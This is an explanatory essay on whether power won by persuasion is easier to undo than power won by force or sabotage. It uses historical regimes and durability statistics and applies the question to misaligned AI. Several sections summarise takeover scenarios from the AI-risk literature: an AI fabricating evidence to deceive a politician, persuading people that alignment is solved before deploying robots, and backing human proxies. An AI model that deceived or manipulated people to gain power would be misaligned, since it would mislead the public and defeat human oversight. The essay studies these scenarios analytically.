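# Is power won by persuasion easier to undo than power won by force or sabotage?

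## What it means to reverse a seizure of power

People who take control of a country usually do it by persuasion, by force, or by sabotaging the things a society runs on. Some of these gains collapse within days and others last for generations. Historians and political scientists have long asked why, mostly about elections, coups and revolutions. The same question now comes up in writing on artificial intelligence, where some authors worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system gained power mainly by persuasion, could humans reverse that more easily than a takeover by weapons? The answer depends a good deal on what "reverse" means and how reversal is measured.

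### Three routes to power

Persuasion means winning people's beliefs, votes, loyalty or cooperation through communication, without threats. The communication may be honest or manipulative, so a candidate who wins an election by lying has still used persuasion. Hugo Chávez came to power in Venezuela by persuasion. He was a career officer who led a new party and polled poorly at first. He campaigned against corruption and poverty and won 56.2% of the vote in December 1998.

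Force means taking power by violence or the threat of it, as in a coup, a conquest or an insurgency. On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the country's elected Marxist president. Michigan Public's *The U.S. set the stage for a coup in Chile* (2023) recounts that jets bombed the presidential palace, Allende killed himself, and General Augusto Pinochet began a dictatorship that lasted until 1990. Tanks in the street count as force even if nobody fires, because people obey out of fear.

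Sabotage means gaining an advantage by disabling or destroying what others depend on, including by cyberattack. In December 1961 Umkhonto we Sizwe, which members of the African National Congress (ANC) had founded to fight white minority rule in South Africa, began attacking government buildings. In *I Am Prepared to Die*, his speech from the dock, Mandela (1964) explained that wrecking power plants and cutting rail and telephone links was meant to scare off foreign capital and drain the economy until voters reconsidered their position. He said members had strict instructions not to injure or kill anyone. Mandela faced a possible death sentence and so had strong reason to stress restraint, though the choice of empty buildings as targets fits his account. The ANC came to power in 1994, after negotiations and an election, so the sabotage did not itself put anyone in office.

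Most real seizures of power mix these routes, including the three cases above. Chávez had led a failed coup in February 1992, with an official toll of 32 dead, and the movement behind it grew into the party that won in 1998. Pinochet's coup drew on existing opinion. According to *Public Opinion, Democracy, and the Armed Forces* (2023), about 25% of Chileans supported a military government months before the coup, and the armed forces had broad popular support. The United States had also been working to end Allende's presidency. Umkhonto's bombings were partly meant to persuade white voters. Calling a takeover "persuasion" or "force" therefore means choosing the route that contributed most, and people can reasonably disagree about which one did.

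A misaligned AI could in principle use persuasion, force or sabotage. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours describes AI systems that recruit human allies through persuasion or deception, hack into critical infrastructure, develop bioweapons or seize control of automated weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds two more modest possibilities: an AI might persuade people to leave it plugged in, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. An AI, too, would probably combine these methods. An older 80,000 Hours piece, *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, lists seven techniques for taking power and notes that they could all interact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence of the relevant capabilities, including persuasion and cyberattack,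 but judges that present systems are still not capable enough to cause a loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

80,000 Hours goes further and calls the loss of control to vastly more capable systems "a one-way transition". On that view, how an AI gained power hardly matters, because its abilities would let it keep that power. But the argument is about an AI that is already far more capable than its human opponents. An AI that still depended on human supporters would be in a position closer to that of a human ruler, and how it had gained those supporters might then matter a great deal.

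### What there is to restore

Reversing a seizure of power can mean restoring who held power, restoring what people believed and whom they followed, or restoring what the takeover destroyed. One can happen without the others because each requires different work. A resignation can change who governs in an afternoon, but no single act can change the minds of several million people. Engineers can rebuild a power station, but they can't restore the lives lost in the takeover.

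Chile has recovered the first of these but not the others. In 1988 a majority voted against continued military rule, in 1990 Pinochet handed over the presidency, and Chileans have elected their presidents ever since. Even this recovery was slow. *A half-century after Pinochet's coup, some Chileans remember the brutal dictatorship fondly* (Vergara and Politi, 2023) reports that he remained commander-in-chief of the army until 1998 and then took a lifelong senate seat that he had created for himself. In 2022 voters rejected a replacement for the constitution his regime had left behind.

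The end of the regime could not bring back the people it killed. Vergara and Politi put the number killed or disappeared at 3,065, and in 2023 the state was still looking for about 1,162 of them. Courts had some 1,300 criminal cases open. A conviction may give a family some justice, and a search may give it a body to bury.

The polling firm CERC-Mori reported decades of face-to-face national surveys, with samples of 1,000 to 1,200 people, in *Chile a la sombra de Pinochet* (2023). The share of Chileans who said the military had been right to stage the coup fell from 36% in 2003 to 16% in 2013, but was back at 36% in March 2023. In the 2023 survey, 42% said the coup had destroyed democracy, the lowest figure since the question was first asked in 1995.

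This is not necessarily a failure to restore belief. If a quarter of the country already wanted a military government before the coup, then some of those 36% hold a view that the dictatorship did not create. The 2023 survey also took place during a time of economic trouble, wildfires and public worry about crime, and CERC-Mori concludes that Chileans judge the past by present events. Judging whether belief has been restored requires some idea of what people would have believed without the takeover, which is very hard to establish for a whole country.

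### Passive decay and active undoing

The effects of a takeover can go away in two ways. In passive decay, an effect fades once its cause stops. For example, after people have heard a slogan daily for years, their belief in it can slowly weaken when the broadcasts end, without anybody working against it. In active undoing, people deliberately work to remove an effect, through means such as correction, re-education, legal reform or rebuilding.

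Passive decay happens only if the source stops. A ruler's power rarely meets this condition while he is in office, since the army he pays every month keeps renewing his hold. Physical damage hardly decays on its own at all, because a wrecked substation stays wrecked until somebody repairs it. Beliefs do often fade, but it can be hard to say when their source stopped. For example, Chileans went on talking about the dictatorship after 1990, and CERC-Mori stresses that they take their views of it mainly from family, friends and workmates.

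The share of Chileans who said the coup had freed Chile from Marxism fell from 32% in September 2004 to 19% in August 2006, but the decline did not last, and by 2023 the share was 36%. CERC-Mori links the fall to Pinochet's death, but he died in December 2006, after the August survey. The share had already dropped to 21% by October 2005, so something else caused the fall.

Active undoing can begin before the source has stopped, though it is easier afterwards. It needs somebody willing and able to do the work. For a whole country that usually means a government, so the work usually has to wait until power has changed hands. Even then, a government may stop supporting the work. In 2023 President Gabriel Boric set up Chile's first state-led plan to find the disappeared. In March 2026 José Antonio Kast, whom OPB's *Chile turns right* (2026) describes as a supporter of the Pinochet regime, took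 office after winning an election. According to AFP's *Au Chili, le président Kast ravive la douleur des victimes* (2026), his government has since sought to cut the search plan's budget by 27% and that of the dictatorship's memorial sites by 60%. It also shortened the sentences of three agents convicted of crimes against humanity, who then went free. The government calls the cuts better planning and denies that it is closing the programmes, but families of the missing told AFP that they see a dismantling. The search depends on funding for work such as digitising archives, and a later government can withdraw that funding.

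### Measuring how long an effect lasts

For rulers, the useful quantity is the breakdown rate: the chance that a regime still in power at the start of a year falls during that year. Call it h, and suppose for simplicity that it never changes. After one year a share 1 − h of regimes is left. After two years it is (1 − h)², and after t years (1 − h)^t. When h is small, this is very close to

share surviving t years ≈ e^(−ht)

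where e is about 2.718. Setting the share equal to one half and solving for t gives the half-life, the time by which half the regimes have fallen:

half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

If h is 5%, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, about 61% of regimes survive ten years, 37% survive twenty and 8% survive fifty. The half-life is 0.69 / 0.05, or just under 14 years. Pinochet's rule of almost 17 years would not be unusual, since about 43% of regimes would last at least that long. Halving the breakdown rate to 2.5% doubles the half-life to nearly 28 years, so differences of a few percentage points in h matter more than they may seem to.

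A constant h is a strong assumption, because it implies that a thirty-year-old regime is exactly as likely to fall next year as one that took power last month. Real regimes may well be less stable when they are young. A breakdown is also not always a reversal. If one dictator falls to another, that counts as a breakdown, but the people who held power before either of them have not regained it.

Beliefs weaken gradually, so they need a different measure, the retained share, which is the effect at follow-up divided by the initial effect. Suppose researchers show a persuasive message to one group and nothing to a similar control group. Immediately afterwards, average support for some policy is 50 points out of 100 in the first group and 40 in the control group, an effect of 10 points. A month later, the averages are 44 and 40, so the effect is 4 points and the retained share is 4/10, or 40%.

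The control group separates the message's effect from other changes in support. If news events had lifted everyone's support by 5 points over the month, the raw figures would be 49 and 45. Without the control group, the message would seem to have barely faded, but subtracting the control group's figure still gives 4. The Chilean surveys are valuable, but they cannot be used to calculate a retained share because they have no comparison group that did not live through the coup.

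One follow-up also can't show how the effect will change later. If the effect in the example keeps shrinking by the same proportion each month, less than 3% of it will remain after four months. If only the committed converts are left, it may stay at 40% for years. Only a later measurement can tell these cases apart. The retained share also doesn't show the effect's initial size, and 40% of a large shift can be more than 90% of a small one.

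### Two traps in comparing cases

Even with these measures, sorting historical cases by route and comparing how long the gains lasted can go wrong in two ways.

Groups choose their method to fit their situation. Mandela told the court that the ANC's members turned to sabotage only after legislation had closed every lawful form of opposition. Chávez turned to elections after his coup had failed. So movements that use force or sabotage tend to face different opponents from those that use persuasion, and this difference may explain how easily their power is undone.

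Suppose 100 movements won power by persuasion and 100 won it by force, and the method has no effect on whether opponents later undo the victory. In open societies, opponents undo 60% of victories within ten years, compared with 20% in repressive ones. If 80 of the persuaders but only 20 of the fighters won in open societies, opponents will undo 52 of the persuaders' victories and 28 of the fighters'. A researcher who counted only methods and outcomes would wrongly conclude that power won by persuasion is nearly twice as easy to reverse. Researchers usually address this problem by comparing groups in situations as similar as they can find. Experiments on persuasion can go further by assigning messages to people at random, which is impossible with coups.

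The other problem is that scholars can study only the cases that left records. CERC-Mori claims to have the only figures on how Chileans view the dictatorship. Another important series of Chilean surveys, from the Centro de Estudios Públicos, never asked about the subject, so someone using only that series might suppose that Chileans had no opinion of Pinochet. Official records also contain errors. Chile's truth commission listed 1,469 disappeared people. EFE's *Gobierno de Kast revisará el listado de detenidos desaparecidos* reports that in July 2026 a DNA test confirmed that one of them, Bernarda Vera, was alive in Argentina at 80. This mistake took half a century to find, though it hardly alters the total.

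Gaps of this kind probably do not affect the three routes equally. A coup that sends jets over a presidential palace leaves photographs even if it fails by evening. A preacher or agitator who won a few thousand followers and lost them within the year may leave no record, so the persuaders we know about are disproportionately the ones whose influence lasted. But an election that was manipulated without anyone noticing will be recorded as an ordinary one. It is hard to say which distortion is larger.

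## The main views on which kind of power is easier to undo

The historical record has many gaps, so people who disagree about which kind of power is easier to undo rely heavily on general arguments. They hold four main views: that power won by persuasion is the easiest to undo, that it is the hardest, that the route hardly matters, and that history is a poor guide to what an AI could do. Most writers who discuss this in connection with AI focus on whether an AI could gain power by persuasion at all, and only touch on whether people could take it back. Stating a view at its strongest therefore usually means combining premises that different writers hold separately.

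### Persuasion is the easiest to undo

One view is that power won by persuasion is easier to undo because it leaves a country's people and infrastructure intact. If a movement wins control purely by persuading most of the population, everyone is still alive the next morning and trained staff are still running the power stations. Only beliefs and loyalties have changed, and those can change again. Opponents can even use the same methods that the winners used. A takeover by force may kill the people who would have led a recovery, and that loss is permanent even if the new rulers fall within a month. Sabotage may destroy the equipment that a recovery would need.

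The view also needs a reason to expect that people will push back. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI would not need to be vastly more persuasive than humans to take over a nation. It opens with an objection from the author's friend, who said that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". Bargains disappear from an efficient market because traders rush to buy them, and in his view easy routes to power disappear because rivals notice and block them. A hacker can take over a computer that was working normally a minute earlier, but a society adapts to new tricks and reacts even to strange events it can't explain. One commenter added that if AI made everybody more persuasive, power would end up more evenly spread because more people would compete for it.

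*Risks from AI persuasion* mostly argues for taking the danger seriously, but it also gives an evolutionary reason for the same optimism. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by avoiding manipulation, so few easy ways of manipulating people should remain. It should therefore be rare for people to change their behaviour in important ways after a short conversation with someone they have no reason to trust.

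These arguments are mainly about stopping a takeover. Resistance that could have stopped a takeover may not survive it, particularly if the new rulers control what people hear. The full view also depends on rivals remaining free to argue back and people still being willing to listen to them.

A similar premise may lie behind OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of the risks it tracks most closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for those risks. One is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to remedy it. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, though biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities did. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its tools for political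 campaigning. It did not say which criterion persuasion had failed, so it may have thought persuasion hard to measure rather than easy to remedy.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society must provide much of the response but did not think this excused the company, whose first version of the framework had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI's present position is unclear. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas, but it may be describing the older version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL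 Training* reports that the company is rewriting the document.

### Persuasion is the hardest to undo

The opposite view is that power won by persuasion is harder to undo, because somebody has to want a reversal. People who live under a conqueror usually know it, and many would take the first good chance to be rid of him, while people who have come to agree with their new rulers see nothing to reverse. The judges, journalists and officers who would normally correct a mistake may agree with the rulers too, in which case the country's institutions are intact but serve the rulers.

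The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave an early version of this argument in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). By persuasion tools he meant technology that helps change minds, such as chatbots, systems that choose what people read, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to say. He expected ideological groups to use the tools to recruit outsiders and to fortify their own members against rival ideas. The second use matters more to how easily a group's power can be undone, because it makes members harder to win back.

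Kokotajlo thought ideologies would have unequal access to good tools, though he accepted that the balance between them might not change if their tools were equally good. A large movement has more money and data to build better tools, and the tools improve with use, so an early lead tends to grow. He expected this to produce fewer, more powerful ideologies, each with fewer splits. His argument also answers the commenter who expected power to spread out, since that would require fairly equal access.

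Kokotajlo also worried that a society that had become worse at telling what is true would be worse at noticing and solving its problems. The important date is therefore when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before any visible takeover. He labelled all this speculation, and he expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He was also writing largely about human ideologies that use AI, so applying his argument to a misaligned AI is an extrapolation.

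*Risks from AI persuasion* describes a probable "point of no return". Once highly persuasive systems are widespread, whoever controls them could take over any scheme meant to counter them by certifying which AIs tell the truth, and use it to persuade people to support their own agenda.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that wants a politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI tells him this, and he also sees a think-tank report that the AI fabricated and many angry emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic. When he asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest it can find. Its advice has usually been good, so he has no special reason to doubt it this time and doesn't try to spot the lie.

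The essay questions the obvious reply that the truth will come out. It argues that because the AI decides what the politician reads, a correction may never reach him, or may reach him as one argument against many. A rival AI could expose the lie, but only if it had a motive and an opportunity. Even then, he might dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake or transfer his trust to the rival. Politicians who distrusted AI altogether would work more slowly and might lose out to those who didn't. The scenario is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes an AI that is trying hard to deceive and a government that has taken no precautions. The essay does not claim that an AI could make people believe something as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3.

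*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI backing a human proxy could take over a nation, since Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each did so. The essay answers the objection that these men were lucky by pointing out that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI could wait too. The AI could also back several proxies at once, put more effort into those who made progress, and help destabilise a country that was not yet ready to fall.

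This reply gives stronger evidence that a persuader can win power over a nation than that nobody can take that power away. The essay points out that dictators have held power for the rest of their lives, but Bonaparte died in exile, and foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. Bonaparte and Lenin also took power with the help of soldiers, and all three men ruled through police and armies as well as through belief, so either force or belief could explain how long they held power.

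### The route hardly matters

If rulers stay in power because of their police and armies, how they first gained power may matter little. In a process called entrenchment, successful rulers use their position to gain control of the offices, laws, money and armed force that keep them in power after they lose support. Once entrenchment is complete, opponents face the same secret police whether the ruler took power through an election or by military force. On this view, how easily power can be undone depends on how far entrenchment has gone.

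*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI with as much power as a dictator could have people build whatever it needed to stop depending on them. Dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, even if constraints from other people and the economy kept them from fully taking over. Modern surveillance would also help the AI keep its human subordinates in line.

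In the comments, a reader asked what an extremely persuasive AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to run civilisation. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilisation on their own, and then take over. In this scenario, the AI gains its position by persuasion, and the robots then make its human supporters unnecessary. The commenter added that people would probably deploy the robots similarly if alignment really had been solved. People might therefore see no reason to resist until the robots were in place.

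Several works fit the view that the route to power makes little difference to how easily it can be undone. 80,000 Hours claims that losing control to vastly more capable AI systems would be irreversible. Writing on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state, and on lock-in, a state of affairs that is very unlikely ever to change, fits the view too. *AGI and Lock-in*, for example, argues that an AI-based institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. But these works are about how secure power could become, and the claim that the route makes little difference is an inference from them.

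The main difficulty with this inference is timing. A general who seizes the capital has armed force on the first day, while a popular leader may depend on voters and allies for years before he controls the army. Those years give his opponents a chance to act that the general's opponents never had. A defender of the view can reply that what matters is then the speed of entrenchment, and that some elected leaders entrench themselves quickly. That reply is reasonable, but if leaders who win power by persuasion usually take longer to entrench themselves, the route to power still matters.

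### History is a poor guide

The first three views draw on what human rulers and movements have done. The fourth holds that this history may be an unreliable guide to AI. A preacher eventually leaves town, and a broadcaster has to address millions in the same words. An AI could talk with each person every day, adjust what it said to that person and never stop, so its influence might never begin to fade on its own.

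*Risks from AI persuasion* explains how an AI could keep people persuaded even if each conversation had only a brief effect. People would only need to trust it above other sources and return to it "before the effect wears off". A belief that would otherwise fade within a week could then support someone's power for decades.

The essay imagines three systems that might have this kind of hold:

- A charismatic avatar talks to someone who knows that it may be lying. About half the time, the person still comes to trust it above other sources for the next few days.
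- A companion forms an emotional bond over some months and influences its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- An assistant proves so useful in daily life that people ask its advice on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news.

The essay gave a 15% chance that the avatar would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each for the companion and the assistant. It called these figures "very made-up numbers".

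Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken people's controls over them, such as voting and consumer choice. Rulers have always needed many people to work and fight for them. If rulers no longer needed these people, they would be harmed less than in the past when people withdrew their support.

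But new technology could also make persuasion easier to undo. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that if people adopted truthful AI assistants before powerful AI persuasion arrived, the assistants could protect them by filtering out manipulation. Few people in the past had an adviser who could check every political claim they heard. So this view alone implies only that past rates of reversal may not apply, not that persuasion by AI would be harder to reverse. History is still some guide, because an AI would be trying to persuade human beings, and we have a long record of how they form and abandon loyalties.

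### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to seven factual questions.

- How long does each kind of power last? If rulers who won power by persuasion fall sooner than those who took it by force in similar countries, persuasion looks easier to undo. If they last longer, it looks harder. If there is little difference, the route probably matters little.

- Is the loyalty that people show to rulers real? Under pressure, people may state a preference in public that differs from the one they hold in private, which is called preference falsification. If most mass loyalty is of this kind, regimes have captured fewer minds than they appear to have, which counts against the view that persuasion is the hardest to undo. Widespread sincere loyalty would support that view.

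- Do real beliefs fade? If they weaken within a few years of the propaganda ending, persuasion looks recoverable. If they last a lifetime, it looks sticky. Beliefs that fade only after the propaganda ends would make the worry about an AI that never stops more serious.

- Can recruits leave? A movement that most members leave of their own accord is fairly easy to undo. If members stay because they still believe, or because all their friends belong, that favours the view that persuasion is the hardest to undo. If what keeps them is mainly guards or the loss of a livelihood, coercion is doing the work, and the way they joined matters less.

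- How fast do people repair destruction? The case for persuasion as the easiest route to undo assumes that force and sabotage do lasting damage. If cities and industries recover within a decade or two, persuasion has less of an advantage. Slow or incomplete recovery would strengthen the case.

- When do rulers stop needing support? If it happens soon after they take office, the route hardly matters. If it takes many years, opponents of a persuader have time to win people back. An AI that could replace soldiers and officials might shorten that time, which would make past cases a poor guide.

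- Does exposure work? If people drop a belief once they learn how somebody manipulated them into it, persuasion is easier to undo. If they keep the belief or refuse to accept the exposure, it is harder. If exposure works only until their next conversation with the AI, then evidence from persuaders who had to stop talking will make recovery look easier than it would be.

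## How long regimes last according to how they took power

In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) analysed all autocracies (countries whose rulers do not have to win fair, competitive elections) between 1900 and 2015. They found that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of a later book, two of the four researchers, Levitsky and Way (2022), trace this durability to the wars that revolutions provoke.

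The durability of revolutionary regimes does not show that power won by force lasts longer than power won by persuasion. Revolutionaries use persuasion as well as violence, and soldiers founded many of the less durable regimes by force.

### Which regimes count as revolutionary

Levitsky and Way define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below. It must involve mass mobilisation and the collapse of the state, and it must set off a rapid transformation of the state and society. The leaders must come from outside the state, which excludes military coups. The definition also excludes uprisings that remove a ruler but leave the army and the social order in place, such as the one that brought down Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986.

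Eighteen of the twenty cases come from a list of 355 autocracies. They are the governments on that list that came to power by some means other than election, succession or coup and tried to transform society radically. The list covers only regimes that lasted into a second calendar year, so the other two cases, Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, come from a separate search of 219 autocratic leaders who held power for at least a day but less than a year. The longest-lasting of the twenty regimes, in Mexico, Russia and China, ruled for more than seventy years.

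Levitsky and Way exclude Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy from their definition because both movements came to power through existing institutions, with the backing of state officials. Leaders who won office by persuasion and then became dictators are therefore in the comparison group, along with generals who seized power in a coup.

### Average lifespan and yearly risk

The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) reports that revolutionary autocracies averaged nearly 40 years in power, compared with 15 for other autocracies. Levitsky and Way also write that revolutionary regimes survived nearly three times as long as other regimes, but add that revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the annual rate. These two figures seem to conflict, since a fifth of the risk should mean five times the lifespan.

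The conflict disappears once we count the regimes that had not yet fallen. China's communist regime was 66 years old when the data ended in 2015. An average lifespan treats those 66 years as its whole life, although nobody knows when it will end. The dates that Levitsky and Way list, together with the totals that Lachapelle and colleagues give in the supplement to their article, are enough to work out both figures:

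| | Revolutionary regimes | Other autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regimes | 18 | 337 |
| Combined years in power to 2015 | 703 | about 5,020 |
| Breakdowns by 2015 | 9 | 291 |
| Share that had fallen | 50% | 86% |
| Average years in power so far | 39 | 15 |
| Breakdowns per year in power | 1.3% | 5.8% |

The last three rows are linked:

breakdown rate = share that had fallen / average years in power so far

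Revolutionary regimes had been in power 2.6 times as long on average as other autocracies, and a much smaller share of them had fallen, so their breakdown rate was about 22% of the rate for other autocracies. If both rates stayed constant, complete lifespans would average about 78 years for revolutionary regimes and 17 years for other autocracies. The 78-year figure is very rough because it is based on only nine breakdowns.

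Levitsky and Way also estimate that 71% of revolutionary regimes survived at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. They use the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each regime only for the years it was observed. Rwanda's regime, for example, counts for the 21 years up to 2015 and then leaves the calculation without being treated as a failure. Applying the method to their dates gives 71% only if Finland and Hungary, two early failures, are left out. Including them gives 64%, which is still far above 19%.

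Revolutions might happen in countries where any regime would last. To account for this, Lachapelle and colleagues used Cox regression, which compares the breakdown rates of regimes of the same age, and adjusted for income, economic growth, population, and oil and gas production. The estimated coefficient for revolutionary regimes was −1.355, which means they broke down at about 0.26 times (e^(−1.355)) the rate of otherwise similar regimes. The ratio was 0.21 when they compared regimes only with others in the same country.

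The gap narrows, with the figure rising to 0.39, when the model also accounts for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman ruled. But revolutions often produce strong ruling parties, so this adjustment may remove part of the effect the model is meant to measure.

### How a revolution can strengthen a regime

Levitsky and Way's explanation begins with how weak revolutionary governments are at first. They take over a country whose army and police have collapsed, and they usually have few forces of their own. In October 1917, for example, the Bolsheviks had almost no presence outside Russia's major cities. Most new rulers in such a weak position look for allies, as Sukarno did in Indonesia when he tried to bring nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into one coalition. Revolutionaries tend to make enemies instead, by seizing property, attacking religious institutions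 or trying to export their revolution. Levitsky and Way attribute this largely to ideology, because a leader who cared only about staying in power would be unlikely to take such risks.

These measures make enemies at home and abroad who fight back, and seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to civil or foreign war. Some regimes lost and collapsed. In those that survived, war tended to unite the leadership, because leaving the ruling group during a war looks like treason. Leon Trotsky, for example, despised Stalin but pledged loyalty to his ruling group even after it had shut him out.

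War also produced loyal armies. The old army had usually dissolved, so the revolutionaries built a new one from their own fighters, and the same people often led both the party and the troops. Levitsky and Way count only two of the twenty regimes, those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, as overthrown by their own military. Stalin purged 90% of his top officers in 1937–38, and the army still did not challenge him.

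Finally, war gave the new rulers an excuse and the means to destroy anyone who might later have organised opposition. During Russia's civil war the Bolsheviks wiped out the rival socialist parties and what remained of the landowning class. In other dictatorships, churches and trade unions have often sustained the protests that brought the rulers down, but after a revolutionary war there may be no such organisations left.

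Revolutionaries who backed away from confrontation did worse in the long run. Bolivia's revolutionary government moderated its programme and avoided a major war, but fell to a coup after twelve years. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way said that recklessly making enemies ultimately gave leaders such as Lenin and Mao strong institutions.

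### Cuba and Cambodia

Cuba fits this account well. Fidel Castro took power in 1959 with a "ragtag army" of 5,000 and had no ruling party until 1965. That party held no congress until 1975, so it can hardly explain how the regime survived its early years. Castro's government tried to spread armed revolution across Latin America, against the advice of its Soviet patrons. The United States backed an armed campaign against it that culminated in the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. In response, the government built an army of 300,000, led by much the same people who ran the country. When the Soviet Union collapsed and Cuba's economy followed, nobody in the party leadership defected. Opposition groups in the early twenty-first century rarely mobilised more than a few dozen people.

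Army growth after a revolution is less typical than Cuba's case suggests. Lachapelle and colleagues compared the size of the military in six countries after their revolutions with a "synthetic" version of each country, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match it before its revolution. Cuba's army grew much larger than its synthetic counterpart, and Rwanda's slightly larger. The armies of Cambodia, China, Iran and Nicaragua did not outgrow theirs, though the synthetic versions of China and Cambodia were poor matches even before the revolutions. If the theory is right, an army's loyalty may matter more than its size.

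The sequence began the same way in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge took power in 1975, used extreme violence to try to remake society, and provoked a war with Vietnam, which destroyed their regime in 1979. Levitsky and Way think the leadership was cohesive, since it carried out massive purges without splitting. Ieng Sary, the former foreign minister, later acknowledged that the regime had invented the conspiracies it used to justify the purges. So a united leadership did not save the regime from Vietnam's much stronger army.

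Levitsky and Way suggest that early defeat is most likely in small states exposed to foreign intervention, but say there are too few cases to generalise with confidence. Cuba was also small and exposed, yet its regime survived its most dangerous years. This may be partly because the United States relied on proxies and an embargo instead of invading with its own army, while the Soviet Union supported Castro.

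### How far to trust the result

There are few revolutionary regimes, so a handful of famous cases could strongly affect the result. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this by dropping the six longest-lived: Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria. The remaining twelve still broke down at only 47% of the rate of other autocracies. When the model also accounted for the type of regime, the figure was 71%, a difference from other autocracies that could easily be due to chance. The test is harsh because it removes the longest-lived regimes only from the revolutionary group, but it shows that the size of the advantage depends heavily on a few countries.

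Another worry is that researchers may choose cases by their outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* criticises this habit in comparative politics, citing scholars who try to understand revolution by examining only countries that had one. Anyone who studied only the Soviet Union, China and Cuba would conclude that revolutionary regimes last. Levitsky and Way largely avoid the problem by starting from all autocracies, classifying them by how they took power and what they first tried to do, and searching for very short-lived governments. Lachapelle and colleagues also ran models that included Finland and Hungary. Revolutionary regimes still broke down at about 35% of the rate of other regimes, or about half the rate when the models adjusted for regime type.

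This objection is stronger against the explanation than against the statistics. Levitsky and Way call an army loyal if it makes almost no coup attempts, and an elite cohesive if senior officials rarely defect, even in a crisis. A regime with no coups and no defections is unlikely to have fallen, so these criteria partly measure the outcome they are supposed to explain.

A 2023 review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* points out that only six of the book's twenty revolutionary regimes had a cohesive elite, a strong and loyal army and no surviving rivals. Algeria's regime lasted six decades with only one of these strengths. Five of the six regimes with all three were clearly communist, and the sixth, Angola, arguably was. The reviewer adds that most of the communist regimes of Eastern Europe had all three without a revolution, so communist rule may explain some of the durability of revolutionary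 regimes. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the models that adjust for both communism and regime type, revolutionary regimes broke down at 29% to 36% of the rate of others.

Counterrevolutionary wars may have eliminated the weak revolutionary regimes without making the others stronger. That would explain why the survivors seem so durable, but not why revolutionary regimes as a group, including the early failures, last longer than other autocracies. An alternative explanation for that difference would need a cause that produces both revolutions and durable regimes. Levitsky and Way concede that they can't rule this out, but reply that the main known causes of revolution, such as a collapsing state or defeat in war, should make the next regime more fragile. This is a good answer for causes that lie in the condition of the country, but a weaker one for causes that lie in the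 movement itself. The Chinese and Vietnamese communists had built formidable party armies before they won national power, and an organisation able to do that might have ruled for a long time however it took power.

### Officers, parties and foreign powers

The list of autocracies that Levitsky and Way used draws on work by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. In *How Dictatorships Work*, the three argue that the habits and resources of the group that seizes power carry over into the dictatorship that follows. They write that military officers and civilian parties establish most contemporary dictatorships. Officers have weapons and discipline but little experience of bargaining. Because many of them command troops, they can credibly threaten to remove a dictator who ignores them. Parties that developed by contesting elections usually lack weapons, but they know how to mobilise voters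 and buy off opponents.

This difference may help explain why military regimes are fragile. In the models of Lachapelle and colleagues, purely military regimes broke down at five to six times the rate of purely party-based ones, and monarchies broke down less often than either. These categories describe how a regime is governed, which is not always how it began, since an officer who takes power in a coup can found a party later. Even so, the contrast suggests that regimes relying on military force alone are less likely to last.

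Communist regimes installed by a foreign power broke down at less than half the rate of comparable home-grown ones, although the estimate is imprecise. Much of their strength seems to have come from their foreign backers. Levitsky and Way note that every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century had come out of a violent revolution.

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy. Democracy was less likely to follow when the dictatorship was forced out. This is some reason to consider how the victors won as well as how the losers had ruled (the subject of the next section).

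### What this shows about persuasion

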